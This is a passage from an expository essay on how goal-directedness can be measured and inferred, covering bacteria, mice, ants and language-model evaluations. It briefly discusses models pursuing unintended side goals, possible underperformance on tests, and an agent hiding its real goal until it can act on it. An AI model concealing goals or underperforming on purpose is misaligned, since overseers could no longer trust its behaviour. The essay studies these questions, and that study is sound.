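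Persistence and plasticity scores can differ. Someone who zigzags toward a goal, always getting very slightly closer, has high persistence and low plasticity, whereas someone who mostly shuffles about but occasionally strides straight toward the goal has low persistence and higher plasticity.

### A bacterium and a fingertip

Lee and McShea tried the measures on recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel. A chemical that attracts the bacterium was concentrated at one end and absent at the other. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction, and its runs get longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and divided the channel into bands, so that conditions within a band were roughly the same.

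In one band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) went toward the stronger concentration, so with R at 0.5, P is 0.045. In most bands P was about 0.04, an excess of two percentage points. Some excess appeared in every band except the one at the strong end, where P was about zero. At the weak end P was 0.16. Lee and McShea suspect that both odd values arose because the camera lost some bacteria near the edges of its view.

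Measuring plasticity required a finishing line, whose position was chosen arbitrarily. Moving the line from 300 to 100, on a scale from 0 (strongest) to 1,022 (weakest), raised the slope from 1.401 to 1.994 and lowered Q from 0.714 to 0.502.

These values may be too high, because the calculation includes only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them. Leaving out the others can bias the slope, although Lee and McShea saw no reason to think it would. For example, a random walker on a line might be watched for only four steps. If it starts one step from a target and reaches it in that time, it has usually taken one step. From two steps away it has usually taken two, and from three steps away it can only have taken three. The typical path lengths are therefore 1, 2 and 3, which gives a perfect Q of 1 even though the walker has no goal.

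The second demonstration had a single human subject. Lee and McShea drew a 17-by-9 grid on a metal plate and hid a heat source underneath. The subject started at the centre and moved one finger along the grid lines until he found the source. He did this 40 times, with the source in different places. On average, he first felt the warmth about four grid units (10 centimetres) from it.

His persistence (P) ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 units, and was highest where he could feel the heat. Between one and two units from the source, 89 of his 136 moves were good. The chance rate there, given the grid and its edges, was only 0.379, so P was 0.44. Further out he had no heat to follow, but P usually stayed above zero, partly because he could see the edges of the plate and steered away from them toward ground he had not yet covered. He was searching sensibly there rather than responding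 to the heat. The values beyond 12 units mean very little, and the last, a perfect 1, is based on two moves. His plasticity was 0.176, from a slope of 5.673 (the paper's discussion gives it as 0.181).

So the person was more persistent than the bacterium and much less plastic. Lee and McShea draw no conclusions about people and bacteria from this, because each score depends on the surroundings as well as on the creature. They point out that a person immersed in the bacteria's solution would be worried about drowning. The bacteria also had a gradient to follow for the whole journey, while the person had to search blindly for most of it, and this difference directly affects plasticity. A fair comparison would need tasks that engage both species equally, and it is hard to imagine what those would be.

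Both measures require the investigator to know what the goal is and where it is, and the goal must not move. They also assume that each path is independent of the others, which may be false even of bacteria and is plainly false of a flock of birds. Lee and McShea set no score above which something counts as having a goal. Such a threshold would be hard to set, because a ball that rolls slowly to the bottom of a bowl makes every move toward the bottom and takes the shortest path, so it has a P of 1 and a Q of 1, higher than the scores of both the bacterium and the person.

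### Agent or device?

The ball seems less goal-directed when the goal-based explanation is compared with a good physical explanation rather than with pure chance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting what something will do. One is to work from its physical make-up. The other, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws explain why a stone falls in a parabola, which a supposed wish to reach the ground does not. But for a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be an enormous list of numbers. Thermostats are borderline, because the mechanical rule "start heating when it is colder than the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature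 near the setting".

Orseau and his co-authors turned this into a calculation about a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A *device* chooses each move by a rule that refers only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it. An *agent* takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from a certain proportion of mistakes. By averaging over many possible rules on one side, and over the balloons and error rates on the other, they obtained two probabilities for any path: D if the triangle is a device and A if it is an agent. If both explanations are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

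probability of being an agent = A / (A + D)

The table shows some of their results as negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
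| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

In the second row, the path is about 940 times more probable if the triangle is an agent than if it is a device, so the probability that it is an agent is 99.9%. The third row shows that the triangle can be quite inefficient and still be classed as an agent, provided that no simple rule would have got it there. The last row is less satisfactory because neither explanation fits a random path well, but the triangle is classed as a device because there is no third option.

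The verdict also depends on which agents the observer considers. In one example, a triangle heads for the magenta balloon and then changes course for the green one. If agents have to stick to one goal, the triangle scores 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device. Lower scores are better, so it is classed as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.3 and the verdict reversed. A triangle heading for an empty corner would presumably also have been classed as a device, because none of the agents considered had that corner as its goal.

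They accept this dependence and call their definition relative. The probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. In one version of the theory they lower the starting probability of agents, since otherwise everything might look like an agent. Relying on the observer's knowledge revives the wiring-diagram objection to Rashevsky, which they answer better than he did, though only for complicated machines. Even an observer who knows all of a Go program's numbers has a very long description of it, so "it wants to win" is still shorter. The case for saying that a thermostat has a goal is much weaker, because its full description is already short.

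### How much does a goal help to predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also follow Dennett in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but they go back to chance as the baseline. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random. They describe the goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score.

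A goal alone doesn't determine a prediction, because a system may be good or bad at reaching it. So for each possible level of success, they construct a model that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Randomness in this sense is called entropy, and choosing the most random model avoids building in assumptions that nobody has justified. The system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is the advantage over chance of whichever of these models predicts it best:

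MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here s is the situation the system observes, d is what it does, k is the number of things it could have done, and m(d | s) is the probability a model gives to d in s. Σ sums over all the decisions, E averages over the system's actual behaviour, and the logarithms are natural.

In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The model that best predicts this mouse also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average natural logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A mouse that always went toward the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum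 for a single choice between two options.

The same formula can be set beside Lee and McShea's persistence for animals with two options and a chance rate of one half:

| Share of moves toward the goal | Persistence | MEG per move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.19 |

The second row is roughly the bacterium's bias. It is almost useless for predicting a single move, but MEG adds up over decisions, so a long enough swim would provide strong evidence. The two measures disagree on the last row. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time is as predictable as one that seeks it, and MacDermott and colleagues give both the same score, although they mention that one could add a minus sign. Lee and McShea would attribute a negative persistence to chance, which seems wrong for an animal that reliably runs away.

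MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on simulated agents in a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent toward the cliff. As they made an agent choose at random more often, its MEG fell toward zero. In a second test, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each side of the corner. The agents still behaved perfectly, but their MEG for the official goal dropped, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. MEG stayed high when the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function instead of using the official goal. Each agent went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a utility function that favoured those squares in particular.

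That search needs limits, because anything that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. It would be pointless, for example, to measure how strongly a chatbot aims to produce the text it produces. The investigator has to say in advance which outcomes might matter to the system, and if she leaves out the right one, the score will be misleadingly low. She must also be able to try out other ways of behaving in the same environment, so a recording of the system is not enough. The ball would again count as goal-directed if she treated the direction in which it rolls as a decision, because it would always make the best one.

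### Tests on language models

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may not want it very much, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MEG does not distinguish the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them for language models, the systems behind chatbots, by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

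GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result for its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with an error of around 10% each time. When there are five blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5. If a model measures accurately enough to be able to average 17 but only averages 16, its goal-directedness (GD) is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

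Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, to find out how accurate it was. They then simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had measured every block that carefully. In another task, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, they had to build those towers while the program changed a fifth of their actions at random and sometimes interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. A final task combined all of this with measuring. The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, and ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

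Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall on the tasks that involved measuring may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 centimetres for one of them, which is more than the height of any block in the game. It noted that it should probably measure each block several times, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

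GD also differed from task success. No model built the two equal towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on that task because they had done no better when they only had to build a given arrangement. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the others at the full task, so their GD was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

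The method's weak point is that it also estimates ability from behaviour. If a model underperforms on the short tasks as well as the long ones, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less willpower, which is plausible but not certain. They also measured only how far each model pursued the goal in its instructions. Developers sometimes train models to keep their answers short, so such a model may stop measuring because it is pursuing that goal instead.

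Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for distractions of this kind. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square through grids that varied in size and number of walls, and compared each step with the best possible one. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. But it did equally well when they rotated a grid, reflected it, or swapped the start and the goal, so it was not just good at particular layouts.

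They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps went toward the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them:

| | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|
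| Runs that picked up the key | 67.3% | – |
| Steps that were optimal | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |

If the key had no effect on the model's path, the model should pick it up in about half of the runs that get far enough. The observed rate of 67.3% therefore suggests that the model tended to move towards the key. It may have acquired a second goal, or it may only have learned that keys are usually useful in such puzzles, which is a reasonable assumption but wrong here.

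Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour is not enough, and they also examined the model's internal activity. They trained small programs, called probes, to read from this activity where the model represented itself and the goal as being. The probes recovered a rough map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. This can help in interpreting mistakes. If the map has the goal in the wrong place, a step in the wrong direction can still be a step toward the goal as the model represents it. But this evidence is partly representational, so a strict behaviourist could not use it.

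### Is any of this objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system, not how much of some underlying property the system has.

Some of their arguments concern particular measures, such as MEG. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system's MEG is zero for any outcome it cannot affect. Every mouse in a maze with no cheese therefore scores zero for getting cheese, because nothing it does there works better than wandering at random. That score is fine for a sleeping mouse but wrong for a hungry one that searches every corner. This is the same problem of the missing goal-object as in the Fountain of Youth example. An experimenter can deal with it by testing the same mouse in mazes that do have cheese, which takes more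 work but does not make the result any less objective.

They also imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. This is a serious practical objection to measures that treat each system separately, as Lee and McShea's does, but it has less to do with objectivity. Nobody can calculate whether White wins at chess if both sides play perfectly, but the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

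Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not help, because different systems can realise the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to train another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They acknowledge that their method may have been at fault. The result is also hard to generalise, since Arghal and colleagues recovered the position of a goal from a model's activity while it was working, rather than from its fixed weights.

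Their best argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. It may want the cheese now or only want to claim it for later. An experimenter can test each of these possibilities by changing the cheese, but there is always a more detailed description she has not tested. A measure gives a number only for the goal she puts into it.

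Every score is therefore relative to a choice of goal, and usually to a null model and a set of circumstances. A relative score can still be objective. A passenger on a train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not moving relative to her seat, and both are objective facts. Similarly, once somebody has specified the direction and the chance rate, it is a fact that 52.3% of the bacteria's moves in one band went toward the chemical.

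The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physicists can convert a speed relative to the track into a speed relative to anything else, whereas nobody knows how to convert persistence into plasticity, or either into MEG. The measures can also rank the same two creatures in opposite orders. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that there is no single scale on which a bacterium, a person and a language model each have a certain amount of goal-directedness.

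The people they criticise claim less than this. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, Lee and McShea decline to rank the species, and Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures are useful to anyone who states the assumptions behind them. The remaining dispute is over whether there is a further fact that would make the numbers right or wrong. MacDermott and colleagues seem to think there is, since they warn that a system with a low MEG may still have a goal that nobody thought to measure.

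## Can behaviour show which goal a system has?

Behaviour can show that a system has a goal without showing which goal it has. A man who digs a hole in a field, looks into it, fills it in and starts another a yard away is clearly looking for something, but it could be a leaking pipe, a Roman coin or good clay. Most numerical measures of goal-directedness don't help identify the goal, because the investigator has to specify one before calculating the measure.

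Israel Scheffler, who raised the problem of the missing goal-object, also raised a problem of multiple goals. Suppose a cat is crouching at a mousehole. It would catch a mouse that came out, so the crouching seems to be directed at catching a mouse. But the cat would also get a saucer of cream if one appeared at the hole. The crouching suits both outcomes equally well, and definitions based on plasticity and persistence do not explain why the mouse is the goal and the cream is not.

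We could test what the cat wants by putting some cream on the other side of the room. A cat that wanted cream would go to it, and a cat that wanted only a mouse would stay. So part of the problem is that we have not watched the cat in enough situations.

### A mouse in three rooms

Suppose a mouse lives in a row of three rooms, A, B and C. Wherever it starts, it walks to C and stays there. Each room gives it a certain reward for every step it spends there, and a reward that comes one step later is worth half as much to it. Many sets of rewards would explain this behaviour, including these four:

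| Rewards in A, B, C | All doors open | Door to C shut |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Goes to C | No preference |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Goes to C | Goes to B |
| 0.4, 0, 1 | Goes to C | Goes to A |
| 0, 0, 0 | No preference, so it may go to C | No preference |

In the third row, the mouse gives up a small reward in A. Staying there would be worth 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + ... = 0.8, while walking through B to C is worth 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 1. Nobody could tell this mouse from the one in the second row while the doors are open, but the two behave differently when the door to C is shut.

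Computer scientists call the task of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy, meaning a complete rule for what the agent does in each state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as

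(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward in each state, γ is the discount (here 0.5), and I is the identity matrix. P<sub>π</sub> and P<sub>a</sub> are tables of the chances of moving from one state to another under the policy and under some other action a. The expression (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R gives the value of starting in each state and following the policy from then on. The condition therefore means that the agent could never gain by doing something else once and then returning to its policy.

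For the mouse, this comes down to two requirements. The reward in B can't be greater than the reward in C, and the reward in A can't be greater than the average of the other two. All four rows of the table meet them, and so do infinitely many other sets of rewards.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the environment, the discount and the whole policy, and that the agent never makes a mistake. Even then, the agent's behaviour in one environment is consistent with many possible goals. But Amin and Singh prove that further experiments can be very useful.

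Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every possible environment, so they differ only in units. An experimenter who can arrange the environment freely can work out the rest as precisely as she wants. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of states until she knows which it likes best and which it likes least. Then, for each other state, she offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent doesn't care whether it stays or takes an even chance of the best or the worst, the state is worth exactly halfway between them. Each choice halves the remaining uncertainty about a state's value, so ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of the range.

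Real experimenters have much less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best single maze left an average error of more than 5 for the square whose value they got most wrong.

No experiment of this kind can rule out the last row of the table, because an agent that doesn't care where it is may do anything, including walking to C every time. The method can therefore show which goal the mouse has if it has one, but not whether it has one. However, a mouse with no preference would be very unlikely to choose C a thousand times in a row.

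### What if the mouse makes mistakes?

The assumption that the agent never makes a mistake is doing a great deal of work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop it. They describe a person as a reward function together with a "planner", which turns the rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's good reasoning, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both. For the mouse, the possibilities now include these:

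| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To be in C | Sensibly |
| To stay out of C | It always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | It goes to C regardless |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It takes whatever is best at that moment |

Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the rewards are. More experiments do not help, since the theorem holds even for an observer who knows everything the agent would do. Whatever someone did to help the agent, under at least one reward function that fits the behaviour, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

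This is not very surprising, because it makes no assumptions at all about how people think. Most people would reply that a mouse that hates C and always blunders into it is a needlessly complicated theory. The more interesting part of the paper concerns this reply. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they prove two things about this measure:

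1. The last two explanations in the table are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else.
2. Reversing both the rewards and the planner makes almost no difference to the length of the program. "It wants C and chooses well" is therefore about as simple as "it hates C and chooses badly".

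Both results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. A third claim, that the explanation most of us would accept is *more* complex than the silly ones, is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that a true account of human error would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible for people but less obviously true of mice. The second result does not depend on this conjecture, and is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

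Yet people judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that we did not learn these assumptions from observation alone.

How much this matters depends on what one means by a goal. If a goal is just an outcome toward which behaviour is directed, then a mouse that reliably finds its way to C has C as its goal, even if it secretly hates the place. A behaviourist can therefore dismiss the reversed mouse quite easily. It is harder to dismiss an agent that usually does what it wants but has one systematic fault, like the bird of prey that tries to kill but only ever wounds. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about economists who infer people's preferences from their choices. Someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily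 want to fail.

### The goals that predict best

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann think we need. According to Dennett, if we can reliably predict a wide range of a system's behaviour this way, it really does have the beliefs and desires we credit it with. Assuming rationality rules out the mouse that hates C, because we could use its supposed desires to predict its behaviour only if we also assumed that it was hopelessly irrational.

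Dennett was not a behaviourist of Watson's sort. The online essay *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* points out that he was willing to talk about beliefs and desires, but ascribed them based on behaviour and circumstances.

Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a goal of this kind is more than a convenient fiction. He held that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it item by item. "It takes the shortest open route to C" covers every arrangement of doors, and someone who recorded only the movements of the mouse's legs would miss something true about the mouse. Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. So he thought the question of which goal a system has sometimes has no answer.

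A wasp in a sugar trap is a problem for this account. The essay *Goal-directedness* argues that "it wants sugar" explains the wasp's behaviour reasonably well but that "it wants to end up in the trap" explains it better. Yet nobody thinks wasps want to be trapped. The best reply is that the wasp would presumably fly to sugar in an open dish and ignore an empty trap, so "it wants sugar" would predict its behaviour better overall. Dennett could add that the wasp doesn't know the trap is a trap. The reply works if someone tests the wasp with the dish and the empty trap, but an observer who has only seen wasps fly into baited traps will get the goal wrong.

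Deliberate deception is a harder case. A bookkeeper who plans to steal from her firm may keep perfect accounts for twenty years while waiting for an opportunity. Until then, the goal that best predicts her behaviour is honest bookkeeping. A comment on "Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux" raises this objection, and the reply there is that a system must eventually act on its real goal to achieve it. That is true, but it doesn't help the firm detect her plan before she steals. The essay itself concedes that, in practice, knowing how a system is built is probably the only manageable way to predict what it will do.

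### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to a certain length. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would be as good at conversation as its programmers, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own.

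No one could build such a machine. Even if there were only ten sensible things to type at each of twenty turns, it would have to store 10<sup>20</sup> conversations. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

A mechanical mouse could head for C by any open route using a lookup table with twelve entries, one for each combination of the mouse's location (three rooms) and the state of the two doors (each open or shut). Another mouse might carry a map with C marked on it and work out the route each time. The two would behave identically, so no experiment with those doors and rooms could distinguish them.

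We have much less reason to deny that the mouse with the list has a goal than to deny that Block's machine has intelligence. We expect intelligence to involve working things out, but many people would say that a thermostat has a goal in the wide sense, even though it works out almost nothing. The mouse with the list also does better than the Ross-Smith maze runner, which repeated its twelve turns whatever happened to the maze. A behaviourist can reasonably say that both mice have the goal of reaching C but that only one of them plans.

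Adding a fourth room would reveal the difference. The mouse with the map could add the room to its map and carry on, but the mouse with the list would have no entry for it. Block's example avoids this kind of test by fixing the range of situations in advance and storing an answer for each one. Real systems that rely on stored answers or simple rules do meet situations they aren't prepared for, so experiments are better at exposing them than Block's argument might suggest.

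In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha describes how the jumping spider *Portia* hunts by making detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of its prey. Experiments have shown that it follows a rule of thumb, turning one way or the other according to whether it can see horizontal lines. This can look like planning, because the spider appears to scan the ground before it sets out. A researcher can test a rule like that by changing the lines, without opening up the spider. The spider can follow this rule and still be trying to reach its prey, but it gets there without a plan.

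### Fact, bias or useful heuristic?

Okasha distinguishes three ways to understand a biologist's statement that an animal has a certain goal. The statement might report an objective fact, result from an anthropomorphic bias that science should get rid of, or be a heuristic that is not literally true but helps biologists to think. The third idea is old. According to Garson (2008), in *Function and Teleology*, Kant held at one point that talk of purposes in nature can guide research without being part of what the research establishes.

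Okasha thinks a biologist may well be saying something literally true when she says that a scrub jay hides its food out of sight of other birds because it wants to keep it. If human behaviour comes from beliefs and desires, it would be odd if nothing similar went on in any other species. But he thinks that crediting *Portia* with a plan would be mere anthropomorphism.

When a biologist says that honeybee workers eat one another's eggs because they "want" the queen's offspring raised instead, this is a heuristic for explaining why natural selection favoured the behaviour, since bees are too simple to want any such thing. Okasha defends this way of talking because an organism's traits mostly do serve one overall end, its survival and reproduction. He calls this unity of purpose, and it can break down. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps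 itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Most of the ant's behaviour helps the ant, but the climb helps the fluke, so a biologist who looked for one goal behind all of it would be misled.

Okasha is most sceptical about the general notion of goal-directedness that Nagel and others tried to define, which is supposed to cover tadpoles, thermostats and people. How a tadpole becomes a frog has little to do with how a salmon finds its home stream. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Okasha suspects that these processes may share only the reaction they provoke in us. Because behaviour leaves the goal "heavily underdetermined", he would abandon "the behaviorist pretence" and look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour.

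The argument from variety is weaker than he suggests. Poisons also work in many different ways, and learning how arsenic kills tells us little about snake venom, but both are still objectively poisonous. Goal-directedness could be objective too, even if very different mechanisms achieve it.

Okasha's reply to Nagel is more damaging to the behavioural account. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that an inner program makes a process goal-directed. Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program when they judge that a process has a goal. Okasha answers that how we recognise something is a different matter from what it consists in. People recognised gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. So even if behaviour were always our best evidence of a goal, it would not follow that the goal consisted in the behaviour.

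### What can experiments settle?

An experimenter can tell two candidate goals apart if they can create a situation in which the goals lead to different behaviour. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson used this idea to separate goals from habits. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing as before, it is not pressing to get the food. Dickinson also required that the animal be able to learn when a different action starts to produce the reward. Okasha thinks this second test is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without understanding what causes what. He also doubts that anyone will find a complete set of behavioural tests, and expects some judgement will always be needed.

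The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down over the course of a day. Light and oxygen levels in the water normally change together, so the plankton could be following either. Artificial lamps make it possible to vary the light separately, and Wright reported that the plankton follow the light. He thought the *function* of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply steady, though Okasha thinks its function is more likely to be avoiding predators. Experiments with lamps can't settle this, because the function depends on what helped the plankton's ancestors survive. To find out, researchers would have to study the predators and the oxygen.

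Evidence from inside the system is most useful for telling a lack of desire from a lack of ability. A behavioural test of ability can't fully separate the two, because the animal may not try hard at the test either. But suppose a mouse often misses the cheese, and an anatomist finds that it lacks the receptors for the cheese's smell. She then has a reason to attribute the misses to a poor sense of smell, and that reason doesn't depend on how hard the mouse was trying. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, she has learned something about the planner without first guessing the reward.

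But looking inside does not replace the experiments. Suppose a group of cells in the mouse's brain becomes more active as the mouse approaches the cheese. The activity might represent the cheese, the smell, or the prospect of no longer being hungry. To find out which, a researcher would have to hide the smell, swap the cheese for something else, or feed the mouse first, and then see how the cells and the mouse respond.

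## Do animal groups behave as goal-directed units?

An experimenter can block a group's path or swap its food, as with a single animal, and record what the group does instead of what each member does. But if a flock of geese reaches the same marsh every autumn, even after a storm has blown it off course, its persistence may need no separate explanation, because each goose would probably have headed there by itself. A test on a group therefore needs a further null model, which describes what the members would do if each pursued the goal alone.

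*Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* compared real groups of these small monkeys with "virtual groups", made by pooling the scores of animals that had worked alone. The real groups solved more problems, and solved them faster. Much of the advantage came from marmosets trying for longer in company, especially after a companion had found the solution. Doing better than separate members is necessary for a group to have a goal, but it isn't sufficient, because it is still natural to say that the individual monkeys were trying, rather than the group.

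### Ants with an awkward load

Longhorn crazy ants are about 3 millimetres long and carry food together when it is too big for one ant. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and people the same puzzle at different scales. The solvers had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious move, pushing the long end in first, fails. The ants' load smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second slit.

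The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) gives the group sizes as one, about seven and about 80 for ants, and one, six to nine and 26 for people. Some groups of people wore masks and sunglasses and could not speak or gesture, so they had to communicate as the ants did, by pulling. Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, reports these results:

| Solvers | Result |
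|---|---|
| One ant | Very few ever succeeded |
| About 7 ants | About half succeeded eventually |
| About 80 ants | All succeeded, given enough tries |
| One person | About 60% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| People who could not communicate | About 17% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| People who could talk | About 75% succeeded in under 13 attempts |

The two halves of the table use different standards. On average people did better than ants, although the best ants beat the worst people.

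Dreyer and colleagues reproduced the ants' performance in a simulation with two simple rules. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls toward the nest for about ten seconds. After that she tends to pull whichever way the load is moving, and this tendency is stronger in bigger groups. If every ant only pulled toward the nest, the load would press against the wall and stay there, like James's iron filings. The ants that follow the load's motion keep it sliding along the wall until it meets an opening. One newcomer hardly alters the load's course in a group of 80, but in a group of seven she can, and the load wanders and gets stuck in dead ends.

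Dreyer and colleagues describe this steadiness in large groups as collective memory. No ant remembers the load's earlier direction, but the load keeps to it because the ants' aligned pulling preserves it. "Memory" is a generous word, since a heavy trolley also keeps rolling the way someone pushed it, although the trolley soon slows down while the ants go on supplying force. The Weizmann Institute also describes the groups as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner", which is harder to reconcile with a model in which ants follow the same rules whatever the shape of the maze.

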